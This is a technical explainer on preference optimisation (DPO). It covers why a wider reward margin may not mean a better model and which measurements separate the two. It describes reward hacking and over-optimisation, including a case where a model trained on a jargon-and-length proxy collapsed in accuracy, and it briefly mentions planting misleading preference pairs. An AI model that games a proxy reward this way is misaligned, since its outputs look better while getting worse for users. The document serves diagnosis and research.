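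Win rate also depends on who is judging. If the judges favour long answers for no good reason, a model can raise its win rate by writing longer ones.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the general principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four effects, which help to separate the routes to margin inflation:

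| Effect | How the measure fails | Closest match in preference optimisation | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | A rarely compared output wins by chance | Quality can fall even with unlimited, correct labels |
| Extremal | The measure and the goal stop moving together at extreme values | Win rates fall at high KL divergences | A single misleading label does harm at a KL divergence of about 0.1 |
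| Causal | Raising the measure does not raise the goal, although the two are correlated | The model learns to write longer answers | Extra detail sometimes does make an answer better |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals manipulates the measure | Someone plants misleading preference pairs | Ordinary margin inflation needs no such person |

Likelihood displacement is hard to classify as one of the four effects. It is partly causal, because lowering the rejected output's probability widens the margin without making good answers more likely. But a causal effect could leave quality unchanged, whereas displacement in the refusal experiment moved probability towards harmful answers. The margin is computed from only two outputs, and none of the four effects describes the omission of the others well.

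### What the choice of name changes in practice

A developer who blames overfitting will collect more data or make fewer passes over it. More pairs from the same source may not help with rarely compared outputs, since the 10% chance of a misleading label in Rashidinejad and Tian's example doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The developer would need more comparisons of those outputs in particular. If the model has shifted towards outputs that are missing from the data, someone has to compare its current outputs, and training on those new comparisons is no longer purely offline.

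If the objective is badly chosen, changing the loss may not help. None of the 19 alternatives in Li's comparison reliably beat DPO, and optimising the win rate directly is difficult. For developers who keep DPO, Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by a measure other than the loss, such as the win rate.

If the problem is reward hacking, in the sense of optimising a proxy too hard, the natural response is to stop training sooner or use a larger beta. The difference between reward hacking and overfitting matters most for deciding when to stop. The usual rule against overfitting is to stop when the held-out loss stops improving, but DPO's held-out loss can keep improving after the win rate has peaked. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that this mismatch explains why stopping after one epoch can help even without signs of overfitting.

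## Which measurements separate a wider margin from a better model?

Win rates can identify a good checkpoint when the loss can't, but they take a lot of computation. Measurements on stored pairs need less, and can catch some kinds of margin inflation earlier. They don't cover what the model now writes, so they work better as warnings than as proof of improvement.

### The sign of the chosen reward

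A negative average chosen reward is a sign of likelihood displacement. This is the easiest check to run because training software already logs the average.

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, found this sign more useful than the margin or accuracy for choosing a checkpoint. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B for tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a model talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up or change records. Each of the 161 preference pairs came from the point where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions. Tang tried 16 DPO configurations and gives details of three:

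| Training steps | Learning rate | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy on pairs | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| 150 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | score on banking tasks collapsed to 0.01 |
| 150 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

The run in the last row had the widest margin and the highest accuracy of the three, yet Tang describes it as catastrophic forgetting.

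Tang tabulates only three of the 16 configurations and gives no error bars, so the evidence is weaker than the number of configurations might suggest. The two bad runs also trained for longer, one of them at a higher learning rate, so the chosen reward may just have tracked how far each policy had moved.

The sign of the chosen reward can mislead in both directions. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the chosen reward tends to fall even when the policy improves, if the chosen outputs resemble the reference model's own. Adding a likelihood term to the loss can keep the chosen reward positive without improving the model's answers. The average can also hide a few bad pairs. If nine pairs have a chosen reward of +0.5 and one has −4, the average is still +0.05. The share of pairs with a negative chosen reward is therefore worth logging too.

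All measurements on stored pairs also depend on the prompt. Tang trained an earlier version without the planning instructions that the deployed model received, and its average score on the benchmark fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Rewards computed with the training prompt can't reveal that mismatch.

### The margin on held-out pairs

The held-out test for memorisation takes only one extra pass over the held-out pairs at each checkpoint, but a wide held-out margin doesn't rule out other failures. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan (2026), who is not the lead author of the gradient entanglement paper, trained a small model on pairs about financial filings. The average margin was 7.12 on training pairs and 6.98 on held-out pairs, so memorisation explained almost none of the margin. Yet accuracy on a task outside the preference data fell by 30 points.

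Splitting the held-out pairs by a suspected shortcut makes the check more informative. In the earlier example of a model that had learned only length, the average held-out margin was 0.34, which looks like modest progress. But the margin was +0.85 on every pair with a longer chosen output and −0.85 on every pair with a shorter one. A developer who reports the two groups separately will see the shortcut. The held-out pairs can also be split by bullet points, emojis or the model that wrote each output, but this only reveals shortcuts that someone thinks to test.

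### Does the margin match how often people agree?

A calibration test compares the margin with how often people agree. A margin of 1.1 corresponds to 75% agreement, while an average margin of 7 would imply 99.9%.

The correct average depends on what the 75% refers to and who labelled the pairs. The table assumes that opinion is split the same way on every pair.

| Meaning of "75% agreement" | Source of each label | Correct average margin |
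|---|---|---|
| 75% of people prefer the same output | majority vote of many people | 1.10 |
| 75% of people prefer the same output | one person | 0.55 |
| two random people agree 75% of the time | one person | 1.25 |

In the second row, a quarter of the labels mark the less popular output as chosen, and the correct margin on those pairs is −1.1. The average correct margin is therefore 0.75 × 1.1 − 0.25 × 1.1, or 0.55. In the third row, two people agree 75% of the time, which means opinion is split about 85 to 15.

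A developer can also test calibration without new annotators. The implicit reward favours one of the two outputs in each held-out pair, and its confidence in that choice is σ(|m|), where |m| is the size of the margin regardless of sign. If the margins are calibrated, average confidence equals reward accuracy. Any excess is overconfidence:

overconfidence = average of σ(|m|) − reward accuracy.

For example, if every margin is either +7 or −7 and reward accuracy is 75%, the overconfidence is about 25 points.

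Applying this roughly to Tang's three runs, using average margins instead of individual ones, gives confidences of 94%, 98% and 99%. The accuracies were 93%, 91% and 94%, so only the first run, the successful one, is close to calibrated. This assumes that the reported margins include beta, as they usually do, and that the accuracies were measured on new pairs.

An overconfident policy has moved further than the labels justify, but the direction may still be right, so overconfidence doesn't show that the answers have got worse. A margin of 7 can even be correct if the rejected outputs are obviously broken. A calibrated margin doesn't prove that a model is good, either. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, the margin matched a 75% preference exactly, but the policy won only 9% of comparisons with the reference model.

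### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy sound alike but can give very different results. Write g for the policy's log-probability of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one, and g₀ for the same difference under the reference model. The reward margin is then

m = β(g − g₀).

Reward accuracy measures how many pairs have m above 0, while ranking accuracy measures how many have g above 0, where the policy itself gives the chosen output a higher probability than the rejected one.

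Suppose the rejected output's log-probability is higher than the chosen output's by 10 nats under the reference model and by 2 nats under the policy. (Each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) With a beta of 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 10), or 0.8. This is positive, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy, but the policy is still about 7 times (e²) as likely to generate the rejected output as the chosen one.

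Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call policies in this position an "undesirable solution space". They argue that DPO can get stuck there because the weight on a pair shrinks as its margin widens. How serious this is depends on how strongly the reference model favours the rejected output. If it does so by 10 nats, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 by the time the policy gives both outputs equal probability. At 47 nats, the weight by then is only 0.009.

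To test whether correcting more rankings goes with better answers, one experiment started from a reference model made worse on purpose. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. They compared DPO with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a target margin to each pair. The share of training pairs in the undesirable region rose early in training under both methods, then fell much further under CPO. CPO's length-corrected win rates were 24% to 28%, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. In this experiment, correcting more of the rankings did go with better answers.

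However, even a perfect policy wouldn't reach a ranking accuracy of 100%. The best policy for the RLHF objective satisfies

g = g₀ + (true reward difference) / β.

In the example above, if 69% of people prefer the chosen output, the true reward difference is 0.8. The best policy then has a g of −2, the same as the example policy. It still favours the rejected output because it must stay close to the reference model.

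For the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1, Yang and colleagues calculate that the best policy would still favour the rejected output in 45.5% of pairs. Perfect training would therefore give a ranking accuracy of only about 55% on that dataset. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The rewards they use raise g by only 0.2 nats on average, which implies an almost even split of opinion. If the typical true reward difference were 1 (a 73% preference) and g₀ were roughly normally distributed, the best policy would favour the rejected output in about 37% of pairs.

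Length also affects ranking accuracy. Every extra token lowers an output's total log-probability, so a longer chosen output can rank below a shorter rejected one even if the model produces the better content more often. Comparing a policy's ranking accuracy with the reference model's on the same pairs is therefore more useful than comparing it with 100%.

### Win rate against distance from the reference model

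Generating new answers costs more but measures what users will see. The win rate is

win rate = (wins + half of the ties) / number of comparisons.

With 805 questions and a win rate near 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points, so a difference of a point or two between checkpoints is weak evidence that one is better.

The generated answers can also be used to estimate the KL divergence. Plotting win rate against KL divergence for several checkpoints, as Rafailov and colleagues did, can reveal over-optimisation and makes comparisons between methods fairer. If one method has a wider margin than another but the same win rate at a given KL divergence, the extra margin hasn't improved the answers.

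KL divergence doesn't show whether a change is good, and its value depends on which prompts and outputs are averaged. Yuan measured a per-token version on stored correct answers to one task and found that it levelled off at about 0.08 nats, while accuracy on a different task collapsed.

Win rates also depend on the judge. Yang and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% for CPO with a GPT-4 Turbo judge, and 34.0% at the same setting after switching to GPT-4.1. The answers had also changed, averaging about 9% shorter, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. Win rates from different papers are comparable only if the judge and the baseline answers match.

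### Controlling for length

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A simple version fits this formula to the judge's decisions:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(a + b · ΔL),

where ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's. The controlled win rate is σ(a), the prediction for equal lengths. Suppose that a is 0, b is 0.4 per 100 tokens, and the model's answers are always 200 tokens longer. The raw win rate is then σ(0.8), or 69%, but the controlled one is only 50%.

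Yang and colleagues report both kinds of win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for several methods, all trained from the same model:

| Method | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 2,169 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| IPO | 1,993 | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| DPO | 1,896 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| SimPO | 1,810 | 23.5 | 25.9 |

The correction lowers the scores of the two methods with the longest answers and raises the scores of the other two. It also moves SimPO ahead of DPO, although the gap between them is small enough to be noise both before and after the correction.

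When a longer answer really is better, the length correction removes credit for that quality along with credit for padding. It also keeps any advantage from style that doesn't vary with length. If the model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the prediction for equal lengths is an extrapolation.

### Comparing a proxy with an independent score

A gold score is a measure of quality that played no part in training, such as the share of mathematics problems for which the model's final answer is correct. Two 2026 papers combine such a score with the proxy reward into a single index. Both use online training, in which the model keeps generating new outputs and receives a reward for each.

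Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, define the Goodhart gap. Let p(t) be the average proxy reward at step t and q(t) the average gold score. Leaving out a tiny constant in the denominators, the gap is

G(t) = p(t) / |p(0)| − q(t) / |q(0)|.

If both start out positive, a positive gap means that the proxy has grown by a larger factor than the gold score. The area under the curve, counting only positive values, measures the total over a run:

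area = ∫ max(G(t), 0) dt.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of beta, then trained it online against a group of learned reward models. The gold score was accuracy on GSM8K. The area was 31 at the lowest beta, 43 at the middle and 146 at the highest. They concluded that keeping the policy closer to its reference model offline leads to more reward hacking during online training.

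The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The reported rank correlation of 1.0 comes from three settings, and three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so this test cannot reach the stated significance level of p < 0.05. In one run, the gap also fell to about −3 million, probably because the formula divides by a starting value that was close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues interpret negative gaps as the proxy overestimating true performance, but under their own definition, overestimation would make the gap positive.

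The division causes a bigger problem for offline training, because the reward margin starts at exactly zero. A developer who used the margin as the proxy would get enormous values from the first step.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, use two indices that avoid dividing by a starting value. One is the rolling correlation between the proxy and the gold score over a recent window of training. A healthy proxy should give a correlation near 1, and a value near 0 or below suggests that the two have separated. The other is the regret gap:

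R(t) = [p(t) − p(0)] − α[q(t) − q(0)].

Here α is a conversion rate between the two scores, fitted on the first tenth of training. The regret gap grows when the proxy score rises by more than the gold score does, after α is used to put both on the same scale.

Qwen3-8B was trained on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model often reached its word limit before the answer line, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The correlation ended at −0.02 and the regret gap at about 1.1, which both indicated that the proxy's gains had little to do with quality.

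But neither index showed how bad the collapse was. The gold score in their formulas is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Before training, 50% of answers to the evaluation questions were right and 40% were wrong, which averages to 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, which averages to about 0.035. The gold score hardly moved while accuracy fell by 43 points. Sahoo and Shenk's rolling correlation would also be near zero for a model whose quality hadn't changed.

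Online training produces new outputs to score at every step. In an offline run, each gold score needs a separate round of generation, so there may be only five checkpoints to compare. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Plotting the margin and the gold score side by side is more informative than calculating an index from so few values.

### A test on financial filings

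Yuan's experiment combined many of these measurements in a single run and repeated that run with eight random seeds. It is reported in a single-author preprint and covers one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Yuan trained only a small set of added weights, using DPO on average log-probabilities per token plus a likelihood term for the chosen output.

The dataset had 647 pairs, 98 of them held out. In 447 pairs, the chosen output was a detailed answer about a company filing and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers, dates and section references. The other 200 paired a correct software command with one that named the wrong tool.

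As the margin grew to about 7, the rejected outputs accounted for at least 96% of it. Their tokens became more than a million times less likely on average, while the chosen outputs stayed close to their original probability. The chosen outputs stayed there partly because the likelihood term is meant to keep their probability from falling, and Yuan didn't run a version without that term.

The measurements on stored pairs showed little sign of a problem. The chosen reward was close to zero, and the held-out margin nearly matched the training margin. The model might even have passed the calibration test, because nearly everyone would prefer an answer with its figures to one without them.

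Yuan then tested the model on three tasks, with 160 questions for each. In the extraction task, the model must copy a company's stock symbol, a section and a date from a filing. In the tool task, it must write a complete software command, and in the routing task, it must assign one of five fixed labels to a user's request.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across questions |
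|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| Tool command | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

#### Showing that an ability survived

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing changed, and a small or noisy experiment can fail to reject that assumption even when the model lost ability. So "no significant difference" isn't evidence that the model kept its ability.

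Equivalence testing starts by assuming that the change is at least as large as some limit. Yuan set the limit at 5 points before the main experiment. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out both a loss of 5 points or more and a gain of 5 points or more. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

For extraction, the average change across seeds was −0.55, with a standard deviation of 2.28. The interval is −0.55 ± 1.895 × 2.28 / √8, or about −2.1 to +1.0, which is well inside the limits. The interval across questions was also well inside them, so Yuan could conclude that extraction accuracy was equivalent before and after training.

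The tool task failed because its interval across questions reached −5.31, so a loss of 5 points is possible but not proven. Both intervals exclude zero, which is good evidence of some loss.

Equivalence testing can mislead if the limit is too large. A loss of 4 points might matter a great deal to a company that processes millions of filings. Choosing the limit after seeing the results would also invalidate the test.

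#### When the damage happened

Routing accuracy didn't fall steadily as the margin widened:

| Average margin | 0 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing accuracy | 93.8% | 85.2% | 81.6% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| Answers with an invalid label | – | 0.1% | 0.7% | 19.6% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Answers with a valid but wrong label | – | 14.8% | 17.7% | 21.7% | 24.1% | 25.8% |

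Most of the loss in accuracy had happened by the time the margin reached about 3. Accuracy then recovered slightly while the margin more than doubled, but only because the model invented fewer labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Wrong choices among the valid labels kept increasing. Testing only the final model would have missed the peak in invalid labels.

Yuan suggests that routing performance fell most because routing's short labels differ most from the long answers in the preference data. Three tasks are too few to establish this. The likelihood term could also have caused some of the decline by itself, because it trains the model to write long prose.

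#### A collapse that didn't happen

A scoring mismatch also made extraction accuracy seem to collapse at a margin of about 3, to an average of 61.6%. The reference answers used "Item 1" for a section, but the model had started writing just "1". When Yuan counted the two as the same, accuracy was 98.8%. Yuan set this rule after a pilot run and before the main experiment.

Lenient scoring can also be wrong, because the change in format is a real failure if other software expects the exact text "Item 1". It is safest to report format errors and wrong content separately.

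#### The same model with a different margin

Yuan trained and tested the models with quantised weights, which store numbers at low precision (here, 4 bits) to save memory. Adding the same trained weights to the original 16-bit model gave much narrower margins:

| Training pairs | Margin with 4-bit weights | Margin with 16-bit weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed or stripped-down answers | 8.12 | 2.47 | 3.3 |
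| Right or wrong tool | 4.92 | 4.02 | 1.2 |

On held-out pairs, the ratio for the first kind reached 3.4. The order of the two rows also depends on the precision of the weights. The average chosen reward, before multiplying by beta, was +0.052 with 4-bit weights and −0.028 with 16-bit weights, so a chosen reward this close to zero is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint. Tang's best run had a chosen reward of only +0.03 and also used 4-bit training.

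#### Probabilities of correct answers

Yuan also measured how the log-probability of the correct test answers changed. This is a useful step between scoring stored preference pairs and free generation, because it tests the model on the tasks that matter without requiring the model to generate text. With 16-bit weights, the average change per token was −0.15 nats for extraction, −1.04 for tool commands and −1.47 for routing.

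This ranks the tasks in the same order as the accuracy results but poorly predicts how much accuracy each task lost. The correct routing answers lost only 1.4 times as many nats per token as the correct tool commands, but routing accuracy fell by almost nine times as many points. In these tests, the model always wrote its most likely next token, so a correct answer could lose a lot of probability without changing the output until another token became more likely.

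Comparing correct answers with wrong ones helps to explain the stable result on extraction. Yuan made the wrong answers by changing either the section or the company in each correct one. Across the eight seeds, the log-probability of the correct answers fell by 0.10 to 0.23 nats per token, while that of the wrong answers fell by 0.34 to 0.47. The correct answers became less likely, but their advantage over these particular wrong answers grew.

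### Reading a training run

| Observation | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Margin grows on training pairs but hardly at all on held-out pairs | memorisation | try an earlier checkpoint |
| Margin grows on both, and the chosen reward is clearly negative | likelihood displacement, which may be harmless | generate answers and see which outputs became more likely |
| Margin is positive only on held-out pairs with a longer chosen output | a length shortcut | rebalance the pairs and compare length-controlled win rates |
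| Average confidence is far above held-out reward accuracy | the policy has moved further than the labels justify | compare win rates at earlier checkpoints or a larger beta |
| Win rate falls as KL divergence grows | over-optimisation | return to the checkpoint near the peak |
| Raw win rate rises but the length-controlled one doesn't | longer answers | check whether the extra text is useful |
| Accuracy falls only under strict scoring | a change in format | check whether users or other software need the old format |
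| Length-controlled win rate rises, and tests on other tasks show equivalence | real improvement on what was measured | repeat with more seeds and a second judge |
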